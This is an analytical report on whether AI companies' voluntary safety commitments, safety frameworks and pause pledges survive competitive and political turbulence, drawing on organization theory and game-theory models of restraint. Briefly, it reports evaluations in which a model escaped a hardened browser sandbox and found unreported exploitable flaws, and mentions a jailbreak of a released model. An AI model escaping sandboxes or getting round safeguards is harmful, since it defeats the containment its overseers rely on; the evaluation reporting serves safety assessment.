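# Do voluntary AI safety commitments survive when competition becomes turbulent?

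## What AI companies promised and how their environment changed

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about its own conduct that no law requires it to make or keep. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test them for dangerous abilities before release, to protect them from theft and, in some cases, to stop work on a system whose risks they cannot contain. These companies also compete, and one that holds back a product for safety reasons gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Whether the promises last therefore depends partly on conditions outside the company, which changed a great deal in three years.

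On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House a common set of eight promises, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test their systems for weaknesses before release, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained system, which a thief could copy. The other promises concerned channels for reporting flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what systems can and cannot do, research on social risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

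White House officials meant the pledges to be temporary, calling them a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies said they would keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there were no penalties for breaking the pledges and no system for monitoring compliance. The wording was also vague. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, when a company has done enough to "empower" its safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

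Companies' pledges at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen organisations signed at the start. Seven of them, including Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, had not signed in Washington. According to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a policy setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below it. In the strongest clause of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories committed, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They kept the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change in public.

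The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies linking what a company's models can do to the safeguards it says it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed such policies. These frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, although it lets them define the thresholds.

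Companies also set limits on who may use a model and for what. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and it initially offered Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected users. OpenAI planned to restrict its Astra model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at launch. To keep such limits, a company has to turn away customers who want to buy.

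### How a safety framework works

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, staff give a model hacking tasks before its release and at points during its development, and try to get its best performance. They compare the results with two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it can, for instance, carry out a whole cyberattack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and put protections against misuse in place before outsiders get access. It must also guard against unauthorised actions by the model before employees use it on a large scale. The upper threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them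 with no human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's own people make every decision in this sequence. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a pause, so the length of a pause depends on the company too.

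A framework also needs a rule for unclear test results. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protection unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it switched on the stricter safeguards anyway. These included automatic filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights.

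Frameworks differ in how much they promise. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six set conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without an equivalent one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic kept such a clause in a footnote for years. Many readers nevertheless took the company's promise to pause as unconditional.

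### Three tests of survival

A commitment survives in text as long as its wording still binds the company. It survives in practice if the company does what the wording requires, and under pressure if the company does so even when compliance hurts its business, for example by delaying a launch or losing a contract.

A company can stop following a commitment in practice without changing its written policy. If crossing a threshold triggers a very burdensome safeguard, the company has a reason to avoid declaring that any model has crossed it. Anthropic gave this as an argument against its older framework. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment and relied on the competitor clause whenever the commitment became inconvenient, which would have given it a motive to understate the extra risk from its own models. They concluded that being honest about constraints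 is better than making a commitment the company will not follow. A company can also drop a commitment without ending the related practices, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pause commitment but kept its existing safeguards running.

Keeping a promise when it is easy is weak evidence that a company will keep it when it is hard. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical threshold, but the same document reported that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, so OpenAI could keep the promise at that time without halting anything. Other promises may never require companies to do much differently. An AI company has commercial reasons to work on cancer detection whether or not it has promised the White House to do so, so Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose whether a pledge changed what they did.

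The tests also require different evidence. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. What a company does in practice is harder to observe, partly because it may have good security reasons to conceal how it guards its model weights. Evidence on whether companies keep promises that become burdensome exists only where events have made a promise burdensome, and there were few such events before 2026.

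### Technology: from "not yet" to Critical

The pledge that the first seven companies signed in 2023 listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of the most powerful language models then available. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI said that its models could not yet pose severe cyber risks. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026, less than seventeen months after the April 2025 statement, that OpenAI's Astra had reached Critical.

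OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen safeguards, then released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

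Anthropic's Mythos had shown a similar jump earlier in the year. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes expert grades of AI companies, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Some runs cost less than $50. At that price, finding such flaws is no longer limited to well-funded specialists, and the decision to release a model becomes a matter of national security.

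The companies were also preparing for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI made this a separate category in April 2025. A model reaches its High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach its Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Since February 2026, Anthropic's threshold has been a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. These thresholds do not measure how much research AI already does, but they show that companies were planning for a pace of change at which a policy revised once a year would be out of date for most of the year.

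### Power: the government as rule-maker, customer and censor

The Biden administration presented the 2023 pledges as a first step towards an executive order and legislation. It issued the executive order, which the Trump administration later rescinded, but the pledges stayed formally in place. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would also withdraw the "AI diffusion" rule, a set of Biden-era export controls, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. For about a year after that, the federal government largely did not intervene in the release of AI models.

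The government intervened against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Four months later, officials decided that Anthropic had made a model too widely available.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response.

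The government did not publish the order, so most of what outsiders know about its content comes from Anthropic. An official did confirm to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

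The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but here it used the power more broadly than before. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the legal novelty was that officials applied rules about transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

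The department first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The suspension had lasted eighteen days. As access returned, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

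### Market structure: more rivals and higher stakes

The seven companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 were all American, as were the makers of the models it named as the frontier. Three years later, four of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute chose to grade were foreign: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) from China, and Mistral from France. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not original Seoul signatories, and none of the four appears on METR's list of companies with a published framework. An American company considering whether to delay a model now has to take into account competitors that have made fewer promises or none.

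Many of these rivals offer models whose weights anyone can download. Other developers did this before these rivals rose, and Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute both defended the practice when they signed in Seoul. It matters for commitments because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model or reliably control its use, whereas Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours. The White House signatories had promised to protect only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so publishing weights on purpose did not break the pledge.

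The sums at stake also grew. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round, and by June the company described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had also filed for a stock market listing and was racing OpenAI to complete one. Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could obstruct that listing, and that investors would have to weigh the risk of officials switching off the company's models again.

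## What organization theory predicts

AI companies have to keep their first safety promises in a different environment from the one in which they made them. Organization theorists, who study how firms, agencies and associations behave, have long debated what happens to organizations in this position. The debate began with *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965), in which Fred Emery and Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute in London argued that an organization's surroundings have a structure of their own, which limits the strategies that can work. They did not write about safety promises, but they examined whether an organization can hold a course while everything around it changes, and a promise commits a company to a future course of action.

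### Four types of environment

Managers usually watch what happens inside their organization and how it deals with customers, suppliers and rivals. Emery and Trist drew attention to the links among outsiders, which can ruin an organization's plans without involving it. They called the pattern of these links the environment's "causal texture".

Their main example is a British canning company that held about 65% of the market for one canned vegetable. Its managers expected this to continue and persuaded the parent group to spend several million pounds on an automated factory, which was economical only for long runs of the traditional product. During construction, the last postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended, and cans became cheap. New small firms began canning imported fruit, a seasonal trade that left their machines and workers idle in winter. Meanwhile, frozen-food producers needed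 very uniform vegetables, and growers sold the crops that fell short as animal feed until the small canners began to buy them. Supermarket chains wanted cheap goods to sell under their own names and ordered them from the small canners, who took more than half the market within three years.

No rival had planned this. The company's managers first defended the old product. The board then split over whether to supply the cheap market, and finally the parent group stepped in. Emery and Trist describe the managers as able people who did not see that separate outside events were combining into an irreversible change.

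From this and similar cases, they derived four types of environment, several of which an organization may face at once:

- In a placid, randomized environment, opportunities and dangers stay much the same and lie scattered at random. An organization can only do its best locally, and small units can survive.
- In a placid, clustered environment, opportunities and dangers lie in patterns, so knowledge of the surroundings pays. Organizations plan for a good position, concentrate their resources, and tend to grow and centralise.
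- In a disturbed-reactive environment, several similar organizations want the same position, and each knows that the others want it too. Emery and Trist compared this to an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Each organization plans its moves around the likely countermoves, and stability may require competitors to come to terms.
- In a turbulent field, change also comes from the environment itself, beyond what the moves of the competing organizations explain. The effects of an action may grow far beyond what anyone expected, or die away however hard the organization pushes.

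Emery and Trist attributed turbulent fields to three trends. Organizations grow so large that their actions set off processes in their surroundings, as soldiers marching in step can shake a bridge. The economy becomes more entangled with the rest of society, so firms face more legislation and public regulation. Firms also rely more on research and development to compete, so some change is always under way.

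### Why acting alone fails, and what might replace it

Emery and Trist argued that in a turbulent field, even a large organization cannot adapt successfully through its own direct actions. They pointed to the National Farmers Union, which represented more than 200,000 of the 250,000 farmers in England and Wales. For two decades it had protected them by negotiating price support with the government each year. The government had wanted plentiful home-grown food in case of war, but nuclear stalemate weakened that reason for supporting prices. At the same time, a few giant firms came to control farm supplies, and a few others came to dominate food processing. The union could not solve these problems by negotiating. A workable solution required farmers to give the union some control over what they grew, to what standard and how they sold it, and many hated the idea.

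Emery and Trist saw two ways to restore some stability. One was a set of values that everyone in the field accepts as overriding. People who cannot trace the consequences of their actions can still follow a rule, and if everyone follows the same rule, each can better predict what the others will do. The other was an "organizational matrix", a cooperative arrangement among dissimilar organizations that tend to prosper or suffer together. Their model was the professional association, which admits members according to shared values and needs little formal hierarchy. They thought such bodies would seldom need state control. An equivalent in AI would have to include developers, governments, outside testers and large customers, since all of them would lose from a catastrophe.

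These remedies are slow. Emery and Trist cited an estimate that new group values take ten to fifteen years to spread through a large corporation, and they thought a whole society would need at least a generation. They asked whether that was fast enough. The White House pledges are little more than three years old, so on this timescale any shared values among AI developers would still be forming. The timescale is only a rough guess, which Emery and Trist took from one management scholar and a common saying.

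Their school later revised the argument about values. *Fifty Years On* (Merrelyn Emery, 2026) reports that in planning workshops the school's members ran, people of different religions, and from ethnic groups that may have been in conflict, cooperated without difficulty on practical plans. Her late colleague Fred Emery concluded that people need common ideals, such as humanity and nurturance, more than common values. If that is right, AI companies with very different philosophies could still agree on safeguards. However, the theory's supporters ran the workshops, and the participants were not competing for a trillion-dollar market.

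Conditions could also become worse than turbulent. In *Hyperturbulence and the Emergence of Type 5 Environments*, McCann and Selsky (1984) describe "hyperturbulence", in which change and complexity exceed the collective capacity of an environment's members to adapt. Members then divide up the environment to protect what capacity remains. Some close themselves off in a "social enclave", where they can still manage their affairs, while conditions deteriorate in the "social vortex" outside. For example, leading AI companies might share security information and safety tests among themselves while open-weight developers and smaller firms went without. Safety commitments could then survive inside the group but have little effect on the total risk.

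Baburoglu (1988), in *The vortical environment*, proposed a different fifth type, in which stalemate, polarization and dogmatism freeze relations among the members. They don't build enclaves because they can't agree. Merrelyn Emery regards this type as a theoretical limit that real environments only approach.

### How a single organization responds

Two companies in the same environment can treat the same promise differently. Four other theories explain how organizations turn outside pressure into decisions.

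#### Resource dependence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the theory of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organization needs things that others control, such as money, materials or legal permission. Those who control a resource gain power over the organization if the resource is important and hard to get elsewhere. Emery and Trist had described the same process among British farmers, who increasingly depended on the few firms that sold them fertilizer and machinery and the few that bought their crops.

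An AI company depends on investors for money, on chip makers and cloud companies for computing power, and on governments for permission to sell. Resource dependence theory predicts that it will give way most readily on promises that displease a party it cannot replace. This dependence can also favour safety. A government that controls market access can demand more testing, and a large customer can insist on better protection against theft. The theory therefore predicts whose wishes will count, but gives little indication of whether safeguards will become stronger or weaker.

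#### Decoupling

An organization can also satisfy outsiders without changing what it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt the policies and departments that society considers proper, because this brings legitimacy and resources, and then separate them from the daily work, which is called decoupling. Among their examples are "No Smoking" signs that protect an organization from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Decoupling lasts because insiders and outsiders rely on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

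Decoupling need not be deliberate deception. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. A gap between an AI company's safety framework and its conduct would therefore be evidence that the commitment had failed in practice, but would not by itself show why.

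A company can also follow its policy exactly and still miss the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a gap between means and ends and considered it more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. They expected it where people cannot easily tell whether an activity achieves its goal. Organizations in this position keep adding monitoring, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main goals.

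Stricter rules may not help. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, examined voluntary environmental and social standards, whose effects are hard to measure. Designers write concrete, uniform rules to stop firms from cheating. Such rules are poorly suited to varied problems that are not well understood, so better compliance can lead to worse results. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and he notes that studies of the standards' effects have reached conflicting conclusions. AI safety has the same difficulty, because a developer can run every test in its framework and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

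#### Structural inertia

Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1977 and 1984 that organizations change less than their circumstances seem to require. *Same As It Ever Was* (McNamara, Vaaler and Devers, 2003) summarises their reasons, which include fixed investments, internal politics, the organization's heritage, legal constraints and the need to appear legitimate. Fundamental change also disrupts an organization and makes it more likely to fail.

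Inertia ruined the canning company's plans because the new factory could make only what customers no longer wanted, but it can protect a safety promise. A company that has hired security staff, built filters into its products and used its reputation to recruit researchers has to undo all of that to abandon the promise fully, which is harder than deleting a sentence from a policy document. Identity can have a similar effect. British farmers resisted central control partly because they saw themselves as independent, even though they already depended on their union. Employees who joined a company for its caution may likewise resist a change that makes commercial sense.

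#### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People break a safety norm slightly, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to AI companies.

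Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the cold could make the seals fail. By then, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. In Vaughan's account, these managers believed the launch was safe and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule.

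Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift and find all of them in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past releases without a catastrophe create false confidence. The division between safety teams and product teams keeps warnings from the people who decide. Outside oversight is weak, since the companies write, run and enforce their own tests. In a company affected this way, staff would gradually change their minds about what counts as safe, and the framework would change to match, so the company would not need to violate it.

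The evidence for this is indirect. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found similar dynamics in each of these industries. They concede that departures of safety staff and repeated policy changes at AI companies are also what one would see if the companies were learning.

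Organization theory suggests a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. If they are learning, policy revisions should follow new safety information, and companies should refine or strengthen their thresholds. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and competitor clauses should become more entrenched. One weakness of this test is that the same event can be both new safety information and a competitive event. Mythos's hacking results, for example, taught other companies something about the danger and also showed them that they were behind.

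### Too little competition and too much

In *Why Would Corporations Behave in Socially Responsible Ways?* (2007), the sociologist John Campbell expected companies to be least likely to behave responsibly when competition is either very intense or almost absent. A firm in very intense competition has thin margins and may cut corners to survive. A firm with almost no competition can treat people badly without losing them, because they have nowhere else to go. Between these extremes, a firm has a reputation worth protecting and can afford to protect it. On this view, reducing competition would not always make companies more likely to keep their promises. Campbell added that state regulation, industry self-regulation and scrutiny by independent organizations also make responsible conduct more likely.

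AI companies are hard to place on this scale. There are few leading developers, and investors have given them very large sums, which suggests that they have room to be cautious. But the investors paid for expected future dominance, so a company could lose much of its value by falling a few months behind. The number of rivals is therefore not enough to determine how intense the competition is. Campbell's argument also does not specify where the favourable middle of the scale lies, so it cannot show by itself whether a merger or a new entrant would make AI companies more or less likely to keep their promises.

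### Whether turbulence can be measured

A sceptic may say that "turbulence" is too vague to explain anything. An analyst can call an environment turbulent after a promise has failed and calm after one has lasted, and never be wrong. The term's history gives this complaint some support. Fred Emery (1980) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he had wanted only to number the four types of environment, and that Trist persuaded him to use more descriptive labels. "Turbulent", he wrote, "seems to have caught the eye, if not much more". Merrelyn Emery dates the turbulent era from 1953. If the whole world has been turbulent since then, turbulence cannot explain why a promise failed in one industry but lasted in another.

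Later writers were often no more careful. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) point out in *The search for hypercompetition* that researchers often apply a related label, "hypercompetitive", to an industry or the whole economy without checking whether it fits. A hypercompetitive market is one so unstable that no firm keeps an advantage for long.

The reply is that researchers can measure an environment before they look at what companies did in it. Gregory Dess and Donald Beard proposed three dimensions in 1984: munificence, or how well the environment supports growth; dynamism, or how unstable it is; and complexity, or how many different things an organization has to deal with. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, show a common way to calculate them. They take the logarithm of an industry's average sales over the previous five years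 and fit a straight line:

y_t = b₀ + b₁t + e_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of sales in year t, b₁ is the growth trend and e_t is the part the trend does not explain. Munificence is the exponential of b₁, and dynamism is the exponential of the standard error of b₁, which is larger when sales scatter widely around the trend line. Luo and Shinkle do the same for operating income and average the results. For complexity, they square each firm's market share, add the squares and subtract the sum from 1. Ten firms of equal size give a complexity of 0.9, four give 0.75 and a monopoly gives 0.

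Such measurements can refute popular claims. McNamara and colleagues use a simple example to show why more frequent upheaval should be visible in the data. Suppose that each major decision leaves 80% of firms performing as before. Over a decade, 64 of 100 firms will remain stable if they make such decisions every five years, but only about 11 will if they make them every year. The same arithmetic applies to promises. If a company has a 90% chance of keeping a promise at each review, the promise has an 81% chance of surviving two reviews but only a 35% chance of surviving ten. This assumes the reviews are independent, but it illustrates why a company that revisits its safeguards with every new model puts them at greater risk.

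McNamara and colleagues studied American business data from 1978 to 1997 and found that instability increased until the late 1980s, after which the trend reversed. Lindskov and colleagues found no general shift to hypercompetition among 266 Danish firms between 1980 and 2017. But Wiggins and Ruefli, in *Schumpeter's ghost*, used two large samples and found that firms in many industries had more trouble keeping a competitive advantage. Vaaler and McNamara (2006), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, found little change in technology-intensive industries overall, but increasing instability among very high-performing businesses. The leading AI companies probably resemble this last group most.

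The measures also have problems. Sharfman and Dean (1991), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Organizational Environment*, observed that researchers had not agreed on which concepts or measures to use. Harris (2004), in *Organizational Task Environments*, tested the three dimensions on a large sample. Different measures of the same dimension agreed, but the three dimensions did not prove clearly distinct. A study that reports an effect of "dynamism" may therefore be detecting the effect of something else.

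The standard formulas also miss much of what matters for AI. An industry whose sales and profits grow by exactly 50% every year has the lowest possible dynamism, because its growth fits the trend line perfectly, even if its products become dangerous. A market with a few large developers scores low on complexity, even if those developers face contradictory demands from several governments. A fair test would need other indicators, chosen in advance, such as how often officials reverse a rule without notice or how many months models take to get from one capability threshold to the next.

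### A turbulent field or an oligopoly?

The effect of a voluntary agreement depends on which of Emery and Trist's environments AI companies are in. In an oligopoly, a few companies could stabilise their situation by agreeing to restrain themselves, and they might keep the agreement because they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. In a turbulent field, such an agreement could fail to stabilise their situation even if every company kept it.

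There is a good case for calling AI an oligopoly. Barkett and colleagues describe the commercial side of the race as competition among a handful of laboratories. These companies plan around each other, and competitor clauses make this explicit. The most dramatic changes in technology, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos, also came from the competitors, so there may be no need to look for forces beyond the companies' own moves.

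But the companies' moves do not explain much of what happened in 2026. In February the American government objected to the limits Anthropic placed on its models, and in June it objected to the models being widely available. As far as the public record shows, no rival caused this reversal. The June order also had the disproportionate effects Emery and Trist associated with turbulence, since one reported jailbreak led to the shutdown of two models. The three trends they listed are also present. The developers are large enough for one release to change the security of software everywhere, they are entangled with export law and military policy, and they compete through research.

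A defender of the oligopoly view could describe the government as one more player, with more power than the others, but this description is useful only if companies can predict what the government wants. Otherwise, analysts could rescue almost any theory of competition by adding a player for each surprise. In 2026, Anthropic could hardly have inferred from the government's objection in February what it would object to in June.

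Each description fits different promises. How much a developer loses by keeping a promise to pause depends mainly on whether its rivals also pause, which is a problem of oligopoly. If it refuses a military customer or makes a model widely available, the consequences depend on officials whose aims can change without any move by a competitor. An agreement among the leading developers could greatly reduce what they lose by pausing and still leave limits on use exposed to political pressure.

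### Five predictions

These theories lead to five predictions about AI companies' promises. The fifth contradicts the other four, so the promises it covers must be clear in advance. Otherwise, any outcome would confirm at least one prediction.

1. Costly promises that a company makes alone become conditional or disappear. This follows from Emery and Trist's claim that single organizations cannot adapt by direct action, and from Campbell's argument about intense competition. The prediction fails if companies keep expensive, unconditional promises for years while their rivals make no similar ones. Promises that cost little are not a test.
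2. Effort moves to joint arrangements, such as common standards, shared testing and agreements with governments. If McCann and Selsky are right, these may protect a small group and exclude everyone else. The prediction fails if companies weaken their separate promises without building anything together, or if separate promises grow stronger while joint projects wither.
3. Visible procedures outlast expensive substance. Companies continue to publish frameworks, reports and test results after they have stopped delaying releases or giving safety work the resources it needs. The prediction fails if they drop the paperwork and keep the costly safeguards, or if both last equally well.
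4. Promises bend toward whoever controls money, computing power or permission. The result may be stronger safeguards if that party wants them. The prediction fails if companies regularly keep promises against the wishes of an investor, supplier or government they cannot replace, or if they change their promises without regard to what these parties want.
5. Inertia and identity keep some promises in place despite all this pressure. These should be the promises that a company has built into its staff, its software and its reputation, including some that have become expensive. The prediction fails if companies abandon such safeguards as readily as they delete a sentence from a policy.

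## What models of racing and cooperation show

Organization theorists expect companies to drop expensive promises that they make alone, but do not specify how much pressure this takes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives exact conditions. Its models are much simpler than the AI industry, but they show which changes would break an arrangement among rivals and which would strengthen it.

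### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose several AI companies all keep a costly safeguard, such as delaying each new model until outsiders have tested it. Each earns R per period while all of them keep it. If one company drops the safeguard, it launches first and earns T for one period. The others then drop theirs too, and everyone earns P per period from then on, where T > R > P. No court enforces the arrangement, so the only penalty for breaking it is the loss of future cooperation.

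Whether that penalty is enough depends on d, the weight a company gives to the next period's earnings relative to this period's. Keeping the safeguard forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Dropping it is worth T now and P in every later period, or T + dP/(1 − d). Comparing the two shows that the company does at least as well by keeping the safeguard if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

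The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later period.

Turbulence lowers d. Let b be a company's ordinary patience, and let h be the chance in each period of a change that makes future punishment irrelevant. For example, a new technology might make the safeguard unnecessary, or a government might rewrite the rules. After such a change, the company earns the same whether or not it cheated earlier, so d = b(1 − h).

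If R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and b = 0.9, the threshold for d is 0.5. Restraint holds when h is 0.1 but fails when h is 0.5, even though the companies are no greedier or less patient. If T rises to 9 because being first has become more valuable, restraint fails even when h is 0.2.

| T | h | d | Bar | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | No |
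| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | No |

When T is 5, restraint can survive up to a 44% chance of upheaval per period. When T is 9, the limit is about 17%. Fast technical progress can weaken restraint by raising both T and the chance of upheaval, h.

Danger can have the opposite effect. If the collapse of safeguards would lead to a disaster that also ruins the companies, P might be −5 instead of 1. With T at 5, the minimum h needed for restraint falls to 0.2, so restraint survives even when h is 0.5. But this only works if the companies expect to suffer the harm themselves, because harm that falls only on the public leaves P at 1.

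Meeting the condition also does not guarantee restraint, because a company that expects all its rivals to drop the safeguard does best by dropping its own, however patient it is.

### Booms, secrecy and trust

Economists first used this reasoning to study firms that keep prices high without a binding contract. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986) studied how such firms behave in a boom. A firm that undercuts its rivals during a boom wins more customers than usual, but its punishment comes later, when demand has probably returned to normal. The firms can save their arrangement by agreeing on a lower price during the boom, which leaves less to gain from undercutting.

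By analogy, AI companies would find a safeguard hardest to keep when a new capability makes a launch most profitable. They might then settle for a weaker safeguard that they would all still keep. This argument assumes that the boom in profits is temporary. If companies expect the market to keep growing, future cooperation becomes more valuable too.

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied firms that can see the market price but not how much their rivals produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. Cheating would be profitable if firms never reacted to a low price, so they start a price war whenever the price drops below a certain level, and return to cooperation after a time. In the model, weak demand still sets off price wars even though no firm cheats.

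An AI company has a similar problem when a rival makes sudden progress, because the rival may have skipped its tests or may have had a good idea. If a company can invoke its competitor clause on suspicion alone, it may end an arrangement that nobody has broken.

Slow detection also increases the gain from cheating. If a cheater earns T for k periods before the others respond, the condition for restraint becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the example with T = 5 and h = 0.1, restraint holds with a delay of three periods but not four.

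AI companies can use a model internally for months before they release it, so such delays are realistic. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine them in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

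If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is high enough, they can sustain one however long they can hide their progress. Between these levels, they can sustain one only if they cannot hide progress for long. Otherwise, a firm that cheats builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could help rivals find out sooner.

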